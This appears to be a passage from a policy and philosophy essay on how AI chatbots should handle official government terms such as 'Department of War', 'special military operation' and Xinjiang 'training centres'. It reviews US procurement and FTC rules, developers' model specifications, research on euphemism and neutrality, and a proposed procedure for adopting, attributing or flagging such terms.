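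GSA has taken a different approach from the Pentagon. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to an earlier draft of GSA's AI contract clause, partly because of the draft's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The new clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, mostly drops that phrase and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA can use the clause now but still plans a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

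The clause still gives the government a lot of control. Agencies can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose, and can suspend a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. Vendors have seven days to report any change that makes a model's answers materially more biased. The clause overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

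Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot when the "military operation" in Iran began, and it answers with the date of the "Iran war". One tester could count "war" as unsolicited ideological content, since the user didn't ask for a classification, while another could count "military operation" as inaccurate. The terms Will describes would support either conclusion, and the agency that makes the judgement belongs to the administration that prefers "military operation". A vendor worried about losing a contract therefore has some reason to use the official phrase. The clause creates this risk, but no agency is known to have used it to object to a word.

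These rules are much weaker than China's licensing rules because they cover only what the government buys. A company can refuse to sell to federal agencies and still offer its chatbot to the public. It can also give agencies a separate configuration, so federal preferences need not affect other users. The rules would affect more people if a developer used one model for everyone and adjusted it to pass federal tests.

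### The FTC's proposal on "ideological" distortion

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for comment. The proposal would cover models that the public uses. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the proposal, if consumers reasonably expect a chatbot to be objective, a company could be deceiving them by steering its answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes this deliberate steering from models' accidental errors.

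In the proposal, the FTC (2026) also argued that Colorado's AI law appears to push companies to alter their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments.

The theory could apply to official vocabulary. If a company quietly replaced "war" with "emergency" in its chatbot's answers at a foreign government's request, users who expected an accurate description would have some ground for saying that the company had misled them. The law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that the proposal emphasises disclosure more than outright prohibition. A company that told users "emergency" was the government's term would therefore be in a better position, so the proposal gives some support to attributing and flagging official terms.

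Critics doubt that the FTC could apply the proposal fairly or predictably. Calvert calls its premise speculative, points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and considers "consumers' reasonable expectations" a vague standard. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that, apart from a few straightforward examples, the proposal doesn't identify which practices would break the law. The center also says the FTC largely avoids the question of when the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

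Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) also raise free speech objections, and warn that vague terms encourage officials to pressure developers. The warning about vagueness is the most relevant criticism for official terminology. Russian editors who didn't know which words were illegal found the official phrase safest, and an American company that didn't know which descriptions counted as ideological might reason the same way. The pressure would be much weaker in the United States, because the penalties are far milder and companies can challenge the FTC in independent courts. It would still push companies towards the vocabulary of whichever administration controlled the FTC.

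The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the FTC wrongly treats attempts to reduce bias as a source of inaccuracy, contradicting more than a decade of research on AI systems. The same disagreement can arise over wording. If a developer trains a model to say "torture" where the training text mostly says "enhanced interrogation", people will disagree about whether the change makes the model more accurate or less. To settle this, the FTC would have to decide whether waterboarding is torture.

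The proposal also would not stop a federal agency from steering its own chatbot, because the FTC Act covers businesses.

### What developers publish about wording

Some developers publish rules for their models, and these also limit what operators can do. The two most detailed documents are OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revises every few months, and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

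By default, Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and to use "neutral rather than loaded terminology". It compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. It also warns against false balance, and wants Claude to say plainly what the evidence clearly shows, even when some people won't welcome it.

OpenAI's December 2025 version similarly makes an objective point of view the default. It forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and lists selective emphasis, omitted viewpoints and refusals to discuss controversial topics as possible ways of doing so. By that standard, a refusal like America.gov's could be a form of bias, although OpenAI lets operators narrow what a chatbot discusses for ordinary business reasons.

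A preference for neutral words doesn't settle which word is neutral. "Torture" and "enhanced interrogation" are both loaded, but in Rios and Mischkowski's experiment, plain "interrogation" had about the same effect on readers as the CIA's phrase. A model that followed Anthropic's default by choosing the calmest word could help the government that coined the euphemism. The constitution warns against false balance, which is a reason not to do this, but it doesn't explain how to apply that warning to a single noun.

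Both companies let operators change a lot. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the operator doesn't give one. An instruction to write "Department of War" or "Gulf of America" would easily meet that standard. An operator can also bar Claude from discussing whole subjects, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere.

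Operators may not use their control over a model's wording to deceive users. OpenAI doesn't let them instruct a model to lie to users, and Anthropic's rule also covers "false impressions intentionally created via technically true statements or selective framings". That is close to a definition of a misleading euphemism. If a Chinese agency told Claude to describe the Xinjiang camps only as "vocational education and training centres", the instruction would seem to break Anthropic's rule even though the centres held classes.

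However, the word "intentionally" leaves a large gap. A model that repeats an official phrase because it was common in the training text isn't misleading anyone intentionally. The rule therefore works best against an operator's explicit order and least well against phrases a model picks up from state media.

Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so they don't stop Claude from faithfully translating a ministry's statement or drafting a speech for an official. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government that uses one of those models can't assume that all the same limits apply.

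Other developers publish less that bears on the question:

- Google's guidelines for its Gemini app call for a range of views when a user asks for an opinion on a contested subject. They help with an open question about the war in Iran, but less with a request for its date, where the model still has to call the event something.
- xAI's instructions of May 2025 told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Over Iran, the authorities say "military operation" and most of the media say "war", so distrust of both doesn't produce a word.
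- Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 gives human control priority over finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around its rules. Applied to vocabulary, this seems to mean that a model with orders to use an official term should object openly or stop, and not quietly substitute another word.

None of these documents has a specific rule for words that a government requires. They seem to have been written with arguments between citizens in mind, such as those over abortion or immigration, where a fair speaker avoids both sides' slogans. Disputes over official terms often involve a state on one side and, on the other, prisoners or foreigners who have no widely used slogan.

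Local law is another weak point. OpenAI commits in the Model Spec not to let country-specific versions override its main principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This exception covers cases where a state mandates a term by law, though it is understandable because a company's local staff could face prosecution. The principle of objectivity would have to override a non-binding request to say "special military operation", but it might not override a criminal statute requiring the term.

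OpenAI partly addressed this in February 2026, when it described how it would adapt ChatGPT for individual countries. It promised that when the law requires it to leave something out of an answer, it will tell the user in that answer what type of information is missing and why. It made a similar promise about information the law requires it to add. This comes close to the notice that the Oversight Board later recommended. Anthropic's constitution has no comparable commitment.

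That promise doesn't clearly cover replacing one word with another. If a law made ChatGPT write "special military operation" instead of "war", the answer would contain the same facts, and OpenAI could argue that it had neither removed nor added any information. It could also treat the change as both an omission and an addition and tell the user about each. A user in a country with such a law therefore couldn't rely on being told that the word had been replaced.

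## When neutrality and honesty call for different words

Developers want their models to use neutral words and to be honest. A model may not be able to do both with official terms, because "neutral" has several meanings that can require different words, some of which mislead.

### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the CIA did to Abu Zubaydah, the prisoner it waterboarded in 2002. Depending on what "neutral" means, the model could give several answers:

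| Meaning of "neutral" | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Follow the competent authority | "Enhanced interrogation" or "torture", depending on the authority |
| Follow common usage | "Torture" or "harsh interrogation", depending on the period |
| Treat opposed sides alike | "What the CIA called enhanced interrogation and its critics called torture" |
| Avoid evaluative words | "Interrogators strapped him to a board, covered his face with a cloth and poured water over it" |

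A model that follows authority must choose which one, because authorities disagree. Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding in 2002, reasoning that it wasn't torture, and President Obama said in 2009 that it was. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the CIA had tortured Abu Zubaydah at a secret prison in Poland. Common usage is no more stable. Large American newspapers mostly called waterboarding torture until the CIA's use of it became news, and then they rarely did.

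Treating opposed sides alike can mean giving the CIA's word and its critics' word equal space, or it can mean using the same word for the same act no matter who commits it. The *New York Times* failed to do the second when it mostly reserved "torture" for waterboarding by other countries.

### Three demands of honesty

Honesty can require a model to say nothing false, to avoid misleading the reader, and to volunteer what the reader needs. "The CIA used enhanced interrogation techniques on Abu Zubaydah" meets the first requirement but can mislead a reader who doesn't know the case. Giving both sides' terms warns the reader of a dispute but doesn't explain what the interrogators did. The description of the board and the cloth is best because it does explain this, but a reader who wants to know whether the CIA broke the law also needs to hear about the court's ruling.

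In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose standards for AI systems that rest mainly on the first demand. They want systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They would also like AI to be informative and not to mislead people with true statements, but they consider these aims too vague to enforce, because developers wouldn't know what they had to do and nobody could judge violations fairly.

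Their standard depends on the statement, not on why the model made it, so it can apply to a chatbot that has no intention to deceive. People could check for misleading wording the same way, by asking what readers are likely to conclude.

Evans and colleagues suggest a method for ambiguous statements that could be adapted to do this. Evaluators would give each interpretation a weight, according to how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way, and an accuracy score from 0 to 1. They would then multiply each interpretation's weight by its score and add up the results.

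The Chinese government calls a camp in Xinjiang a "vocational training centre". Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of readers imagine a school that people attend by choice, an interpretation with an accuracy of 0.1. The other 20% recognise the phrase as the government's name for a place of detention, an interpretation with an accuracy of 0.9. The phrase then scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If the proportions were reversed, as they might be among readers who follow the subject, it would score 0.74.

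Evans and colleagues used a different kind of example, such as "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of its height but not its volume. But the calculation shows how the same phrase can be acceptable for some readers and misleading for others. It leaves out any effect a word has on people who already know the facts, and the experiments on "torture" suggest that such an effect exists.

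The third demand, to volunteer what readers need, mostly falls outside their standard, which almost always lets a system stay silent. They expect users to ask follow-up questions instead, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind. This could work well for a suspicious user, but a reader misled by a euphemism may not realize there is anything to ask, so the model has to mention the missing fact unprompted.

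### Words that describe and evaluate

A model can't always avoid evaluative words without losing information, because some words describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the ideas these words express thick concepts. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) defines a thick term, roughly, as one whose conditions of use include both descriptive and evaluative criteria. To call an act torture is both to say that someone deliberately inflicted severe suffering and to condemn it. "Wrong" only condemns an act and "poured water over his face" only describes one, so neither is a thick term.

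Philosophers disagree about whether condemnation is part of the meaning of "torture". Pekka Väyrynen, whom Plunkett and Sundell cite, thinks that only the descriptive conditions are. If he is right, calling an act "torture" means only that it fits the description, and the condemnation comes from what nearly everyone thinks of such acts. A company could then let its model use the word and still say truthfully that the model takes no moral position, though readers would probably take the word as a condemnation anyway.

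Replacing "torture" with "harsh interrogation" doesn't solve the problem. "Harsh" is evaluative too, and it tells the reader less about what happened.

### Arguments about how to use a word

People who agree about every detail of waterboarding can still disagree about whether it is torture. Plunkett and Sundell explain this with two cooks who taste the same chili. One says it is spicy and the other says it isn't. They agree about the taste, but each is arguing for a different threshold for "spicy", and the threshold matters because cooks stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each speaker uses a word in a different sense and, by doing so, argues for that sense. They think the same happens when people argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, or whether the American campaign against drugs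 is a war.

In Plunkett and Sundell's version of the waterboarding dispute, one speaker follows the United Nations and counts as torture any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows the Justice Department's 2002 position that the pain must be as severe as the pain that accompanies death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Each speaker says something true by their own definition. They still disagree about which definition people should use when deciding how to treat prisoners, and Plunkett and Sundell think this is well worth arguing about.

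If they are right, a chatbot can't find the neutral word by learning more about waterboarding, and it takes part in the negotiation whether it uses the word "torture" or avoids it.

Not every moral argument is about which word to use. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques objects that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. For example, someone could accept that waterboarding is torture and defend it as necessary to prevent an attack. A chatbot could say "torture" in that argument without taking a side, because both sides already use the word.

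The two definitions are also less independent than the example suggests. The Justice Department was interpreting a federal law Congress had passed to carry out the UN convention against torture, and both texts refer to "severe" pain or suffering. Its lawyers therefore claimed to be following the same standard as their critics. The department withdrew its 2002 memo in 2004 and dropped the comparison with organ failure, but its lawyers still concluded in 2005 that waterboarding was legal.

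### Why official terms are not all matters of opinion

If speakers can choose what they mean by a word, an official can defend almost any term. When someone objects that people couldn't leave the training centres in Xinjiang, the official can reply that "training centre" means any place that gives lessons.

Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, studies disputes over whether a question is factual or a matter of interpretation. Her main case is the 1619 Project, a 2019 collection in the *New York Times Magazine* that placed slavery at the centre of American history. It included the claim that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence. Several historians called this a factual error, while the magazine defended it as interpretation.

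Rudolph concludes that the side calling a dispute interpretive is nearly always right about that, because people really can use words in unusual ways. But being right about that doesn't make their usage a good one. She imagines someone who says that broccoli is a fruit and, on hearing that it has no seeds, rejects the usual way of classifying fruit. This person hasn't made a factual mistake, but nobody else has any reason to adopt the classification. She gives four common grounds for criticising a usage:

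- It departs a long way from how most people use the word.
- It causes moral harm or makes such harm harder to recognise.
- It ignores useful scientific categories.
- The speaker adopted it in bad faith, for example by using a standard that they wouldn't accept in another setting.

"Training centre" does badly on all of these except the scientific one, which hardly applies. Most people expect to be able to leave a training centre, so the name hides the detention. Chinese officials also probably wouldn't accept the term for a foreign camp that held Chinese citizens without trial and taught them a language.

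The Justice Department's 2002 definition of torture has similar faults. It departed from decades of newspaper usage, and it helped interrogators do things that most people would have recognised as torture. It was also more lenient than the standard the United States had applied to Japanese soldiers, whom American tribunals punished for similar methods after the Second World War.

"Gulf of America" departs from common usage but doesn't hide any harm. "Military operation" is more mixed. The phrase fits ordinary usage, since armed forces do carry out operations in Iran. The problem arises when officials also deny that the fighting is a war, because that denial departs much further from ordinary usage than the phrase does.

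Facts can settle a dispute when both sides accept the same definition. Rudolph notes that two people who agree to use the US government's definition of the Midwest can find out whether it includes Buffalo. Similarly, two people who accept the Genocide Convention's definition can argue about evidence of intent, and a court can decide between them. The same sentence can be a factual claim in one conversation and a proposal about how to use a word in another, so a developer who sorted words in advance into factual and contested ones would misjudge some conversations.

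An official denial doesn't show that a question is open, either. Evans and colleagues treat a question as easy to settle if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. They observe that the questions powerful interests try to influence overlap with the questions on which evidence is ambiguous, but aren't always the same. So when American officials disputed the word "torture", their denial didn't by itself show that the evidence was ambiguous.

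### How far a government's authority over words extends

The case for using a government's terms is strongest for names. Someone has to choose them, and an elected government has a better claim to do that than an AI company. Following its decision also keeps maps, addresses and laws consistent. Experts can settle terms in a similar way. Many people accepted the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of a planet, which excluded Pluto, because astronomers had good scientific reasons for it.

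A government's authority over names doesn't give it the same authority over classifications. Rudolph gives the example of activists in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries who said that a husband who forced his wife to have sex had raped her. At the time, the law often didn't classify this as rape. A model that took its definition from the law would have told some women whose husbands had forced them to have sex that they hadn't been raped. It could truthfully have told them that the law didn't treat the act as rape, which is a different claim and useful to know.

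### Plain description and its limits

Plain description seems the most honest default. "Guards held people behind barbed wire and taught them Mandarin" lets readers judge whether the place was a school or a prison. Anyone who rejects the sentence has to dispute a fact that other people can check, such as whether there was barbed wire.

A writer still has to choose which facts to include. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques of covert political bias, several of which need no loaded words. A writer can leave out the background to an event, bury an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph, or tell one person's story instead of describing the wider pattern.

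A plain description can also leave out a classification that readers need. The sentence "Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995" is accurate, but it omits the International Court of Justice's 2007 ruling that these killings were genocide. Someone who denies the genocide could accept the sentence. When a competent court has applied a settled definition, leaving out its finding to sound neutral makes the answer less honest.

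### If no vocabulary is neutral

Some people argue that a search for neutral words is bound to fail because every word reflects someone's point of view. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 British poll that gives this some support. In the poll, 22% of respondents thought the BBC had a left-wing bias and 18% thought it had a right-wing one, but 41% of left-wing respondents thought it leaned right and 50% of right-wing respondents thought it leaned left. A chatbot that used the BBC's vocabulary would presumably get similar complaints from both sides, and its developer's idea of the middle would be one more political position.

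Menzner and Leidner recommend judging bias by how individual sentences work rather than by where a news outlet stands between left and right. A reader can check, for example, whether a sentence hides who gave an order without first deciding whether the order was right.

Some words are also better than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. "Detention centre" may carry some criticism of the Chinese government, but it conveys that the people inside couldn't go home, while "training centre" suggests that they could. The argument that no word is neutral is a good reason for a developer not to present its model's wording as free of any viewpoint, but it doesn't justify using the state's word, which has a viewpoint too.

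### Who sets the standard of truth

A rule that AI must be truthful needs someone to decide what is true, and that person or institution may abuse the power. In one scenario that Evans and colleagues describe, politicians appoint sympathetic judges to the body that rules on AI's statements. Later judges rely on the early rulings as precedents, or use AI systems that the first judges approved, so the original bias lasts for years. Russia's law against false information about its army shows how easily a state can protect its own account in the name of truth.

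A company could also impose its vocabulary by training its model to replace every official term with the word its staff preferred. Users in many countries would then get one company's vocabulary instead of their government's. A company can't imprison anyone for using other words, and its users can switch to another chatbot. But people can read a government's decree, while a company's word choices may be visible only in its model's answers.

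Evans and colleagues propose several safeguards. AI systems should be free to express almost any view with suitable caveats, even one that the official evaluators would probably call false. Evaluators should rely more on evidence than on precedent. Several evaluating bodies would be harder for one group to control than a single body, though having more of them would also raise the chance that some group controls at least one. The rules should aim to prevent egregious untruths, not to make AI systems agree with each other.

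This last safeguard makes the rules harder to abuse, but it also lets most official euphemisms through, because a careful official can avoid saying anything clearly false. A rule against misleading wording would catch more euphemisms, but its enforcers would have to judge what readers will conclude. A government could use that discretion to ban "war" by claiming that the word misleads readers about a limited operation.

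This discretion would be smaller if anyone who called a word misleading had to name the fact it hides. Critics of "training centre" can say that people weren't free to leave, and others can check whether that is true. A government that objected to "war" would struggle to name a fact about the fighting that the word hides. The requirement wouldn't stop a state that controls the investigators, but it would make abuse easier for outsiders to see.

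### Measuring neutrality between left and right

Phan and colleagues measured neutrality as whether a model treats opposed sides alike. They chose 50 pairs of subjects from American and Western politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They made the same request about both subjects in a pair, such as asking for evidence that socialism is bad and evidence that capitalism is bad. There were five types of request and four judgements (good, bad, right and wrong), so each model answered 1,000 pairs of prompts.

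GPT-5.5 acted as the judge and gave two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it read both answers in a pair and rated how differently they treated their subjects, checking for the listed techniques, such as using euphemisms for one side and giving unequal arguments equal weight. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rated each answer separately on how fully the answer did what the user asked.

A model that hedges everything scores high on sentiment, because it treats both sides alike, but low on helpfulness. A model that argues uncritically for whatever the prompt suggests gets the opposite scores.

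The second result is less obvious, because a model could attack socialism and capitalism equally hard. Phan and colleagues explain that each answer would still be manipulative on its own. Their sentiment score therefore seems to measure one-sidedness within an answer as well as differences between answers.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
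| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with even-handedness instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Several of the companies have since released newer models, but the two Claude rows illustrate a more general problem. Telling a model to be even-handed may mostly make it more cautious. The instructions that Anthropic gives Claude on its own website made Claude's answers more alike in tone and less helpful by about the same amount.

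Phan and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, they gave the highest rewards to answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and no reward to unhelpful answers. On the other half, they rewarded only helpfulness. Scores for both neutrality and helpfulness rose.

They also ran Anthropic's Even-handedness test, which checks whether a model helps or declines both sides equally. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 90% on it, but both scored below 40% for Sentiment Consistency. A model can evidently help both sides equally often and still word its answers to them very differently.

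These scores have weaknesses. Helpfulness Consistency averages over all answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other could score the same as one that half-helped both. GPT-5.5 judged its own answers as well as the other models', though Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. One sets "systemic racism" against "rugged individualism", but the first names an injustice and the second is an attitude to life, so a fair writer would describe them differently.

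### A state and the people it detains

Phan and colleagues suggest that their training could work for other political systems if developers chose subjects from those countries. That seems plausible for rival parties, which make similar kinds of claims and compete for the same offices. A government and the people it detains are much harder to pair. The prompt "Tell me how bad the Chinese government's policy in Xinjiang is" has no counterpart about the detainees, because they had no policy, so it would be absurd to criticise both sides equally.

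The detainees also have far less chance to spread their own terms. Most can speak freely only after they leave the country, if they ever do. A model meant to give both sides' terms equal space might therefore find an official phrase in thousands of documents and no agreed phrase from the detainees.

Rewarding AI systems for choosing the midpoint between competing accounts would make this worse, because a government could move the midpoint by making its own account more extreme. Suppose officials call a camp a school and survivors call it a prison. The midpoint might be a strict boarding school. If the officials then deny that the camp exists, the midpoint moves further from what the survivors describe, although nothing inside the camp has changed. Political parties exaggerate too, but their rivals can answer them in public.

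Comparing a state with other states would make more sense. Liu and colleagues did this for refusals by changing only the cities and the government in a request. A tester could do the same for vocabulary by describing a camp with a fence, lessons and no trials, and changing only whether China, the United States or an invented country runs it. If the model wrote "training centre" for one country and "detention camp" for another, it would be treating the same act differently. But a model could pass by calling every camp a training centre, so the tester would also have to check whether readers of its answers understood that the people inside couldn't leave.

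## When to adopt, attribute, flag or decline an official term

Testers can swap the governments in a question to check whether a model treats similar acts alike, but this doesn't show which word the model should use. Developers also need a rule for that, and the rules AI companies publish don't specifically cover terms that a state requires. Research on euphemism and censorship is enough to propose such a rule, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

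### Six questions to ask in order

| Question | Answer | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model speaking in its own voice? | No, it is quoting, translating or drafting | Keeps the term and puts any comment outside the text |
| What kind of word is it? | A name | Adopts it if readers will recognise it, and otherwise attributes it |
| | A classification | Adopts it if an accepted definition clearly fits, and otherwise attributes it |
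| | A redescription | Checks what the word hides |
| Does the word imply something false, or hide a fact the reader needs? | No | Can adopt it |
| | Yes | Declines it, or flags it by stating the fact |
| Is there a plain description that most parties could accept? | Yes | Uses it, and attributes the official term once if the reader may meet it elsewhere |
| | No | Attributes each side's term and says what the evidence shows |
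| Could a different word get the user punished? | Yes | Keeps the required term in anything the user will hand in or publish |
| Is the model under a restriction that affects the answer? | Yes | Tells the user |

A model should first consider whether it is writing in its own voice or someone else's, because that determines who is making the claim. Someone who reads a translation of a ministry's statement wants to know what the ministry said, so a translator who corrects its vocabulary misreports it. In a summary, the model writes in its own voice. If it summarizes a Russian ministry's press release as "The special military operation is going to plan," it makes the claim itself, so it should attribute the statement to the ministry.

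A model can use a minister's euphemisms when drafting the minister's speech, because the audience knows who is speaking. It should refuse if the same ministry asks for fifty letters to newspapers under the names of invented citizens, because readers can't tell whose words they are.

A model should conclude that a word hides something only if the model or its developer can name the missing fact, a requirement that keeps flags rare. If neither can, the model should treat the word as acceptable, even if the developer's staff dislike it.

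A description is plain if anyone who rejects it has to dispute a fact that others can check. It doesn't need everyone's agreement. The Chinese government, for example, denies that it held people in Xinjiang against their will, but if its denial were enough to rule out that description, it could rule out any accurate one. When the evidence for the fact is strong, the model can state it without attribution.

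A government requirement alone shouldn't decide how the model handles a term, because required terms can be harmless, misleading or even harsh. The requirement matters when it endangers the user or restricts the model. The risk of punishment affects what the model puts into a user's document, but it never justifies telling the user something false.

### Experiments on warnings and attribution

The procedure relies on attributing and flagging loaded terms, so it matters whether doing so weakens their effect on readers. No experiment seems to have tested a chatbot that flags an official euphemism. The closest studies concern warnings about AI systems and about misinformation, and their results differ.

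*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested biased completions for their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people before and after the task that the AI was biased, "and nothing helped". Participants mostly didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views. This is discouraging for flags, because official terms also influence people through supplied wording they may not notice.

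Specific warnings seem to help more than general ones. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants in a medical task what percentage of an AI system's recommendations were wrong. Participants followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions when the message emphasised the risk of error than when it emphasised accuracy. In an experiment by Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010), a detailed warning about how misinformation keeps influencing people reduced the influence of retracted news but didn't remove it. A general reminder that media don't always check facts did less.

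A warning can also make people reject accurate information. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' consensus. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

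| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | -1.20 | – |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | -0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with the details and photograph | -0.86 | 28% |

A fourth group read only that models have biases which companies try to correct. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this general notice. Of the people who saw the strongest warning, 22.1% abandoned their misconception, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message. Those who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more, so it didn't simply make them lose interest.

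ChatGPT was defending the better-supported view in these conversations, so the warnings left more people with a mistaken belief. A flag that attacks a government's general honesty could similarly lead readers to dismiss accurate statements from that government, so it seems safer to flag only the word.

The effect of attribution probably depends on what the reader thinks of the source. Druckman (2001) attributed the same arguments about aid to the poor to either Colin Powell, the former general, or Jerry Springer, a talk-show host. The framing changed people's opinions only when they thought it came from Powell. "What the Chinese government calls a training centre" may therefore make a sceptical reader doubt the term and reassure one who trusts Beijing. Someone who knows little about China may learn only that the place has an official name.

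These results are a reason to rely on facts more than on warnings. Walker and colleagues found that details about an act reduced but did not eliminate the effect of a euphemism. A model should therefore describe the act, then attribute the official term, then stop using it. When it flags a word, it should state the missing fact in the same sentence and not just call the word "controversial".

### The US Department of War

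Almost all readers will know which department the name "Department of War" refers to, but "Department of Defense" is still the legal name. Executive Order 14347, as printed in the Federal Register, lets officials use the new name in correspondence, public statements, ceremonies and non-statutory documents within the executive branch.

The annual defence bill could change the department's legal name. EconoTimes reported that the House had passed a version making the change and that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, by 18 votes to 9. PBS's *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming* said Congress might not finish the bill until after the midterm elections. In late October the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, was still urging lawmakers to keep the new name in the bill, and in mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee was still using the old name.

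Supporters and opponents largely agree about who can change the legal name. Parnell wants Congress to put the new one into law. In Jurist's *Only Congress Can Rename a Cabinet Department. The Senate Should Say No* (2026), David Crane, a former United Nations war crimes prosecutor, wants the Senate to reject it. A chatbot can therefore describe the situation in words that both should accept. If a user asks whether the Pentagon has a new name, it could answer:

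> "As of mid-November 2026, its legal name is still the Department of Defense, and will remain so unless Congress changes it. A 2025 executive order lets officials call it the Department of War."

A final bill could make this answer wrong within weeks, so a model with web access should check before giving it.

In most other conversations the model can use whichever name the user did. It should write "Department of Defense" when it cites a statute or drafts a contract that depends on one. The executive order directs agencies not to let the new titles cause confusion about legal or international obligations. An office in the Pentagon can tell its chatbot to write "Department of War" everywhere else, because the name does not mislead the people who use that service.

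A model can use the name without endorsing the argument for it. According to the order, the name "ensures peace through strength". A model should attribute that claim because it is about the name's effects on other countries. EconoTimes points out that neither the order nor Parnell's article measures whether allies or adversaries have behaved differently.

If Congress passes the change, "Department of War" should become the model's usual name for the department. Both versions of the bill would also treat references to the old name in existing laws, maps and records as references to the new one. That would settle what those documents mean in law, but a model should still call Robert McNamara the Secretary of Defense during the Vietnam War, because that was his title at the time.

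### A reader abroad who asks about the "special military operation"

Suppose someone in Brazil asks, "When did Russia's special military operation start?" The phrase is a redescription that leaves out the invasion, and Russian officials have also used it to deny that they started a war. The fighting clearly fits the ordinary meaning of "war". The model can decline the phrase and attribute it once, since the user will probably see it again:

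> "The war began on February 24, 2022, when Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Russia's government calls it a 'special military operation'."

This answers the question in the first sentence and doesn't correct the user. The user may support the invasion or may have copied the phrase from a headline, and the model can answer without determining which.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models tend to favour the side whose terms and assumptions a question uses, so a longer answer needs more care. Before answering, a model could restate the question to itself in plain words, for example by changing "Has the operation liberated Donbas?" to "How much of Donbas does Russia control, and how did it gain that control?"

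The same rule applies to terms used by critics. If the user asks about "Russia's genocide in Ukraine", the model can describe the killings and deportations in its own voice, but it should attribute "genocide" to the governments and scholars who use the word, unless a competent court has found that genocide occurred.

### A student in Russia who has to use the term

A Russian student asks for help with an essay and explains that the teacher expects "special military operation". The model is drafting for the student, so the term is the student's, not the model's. Avoiding the term could also put the student or their family in danger. In 2022 a school in Yefremov called the police after a girl, Maria Moskalyova, drew an anti-war picture. The authorities then investigated her father, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison for his own posts about the war.

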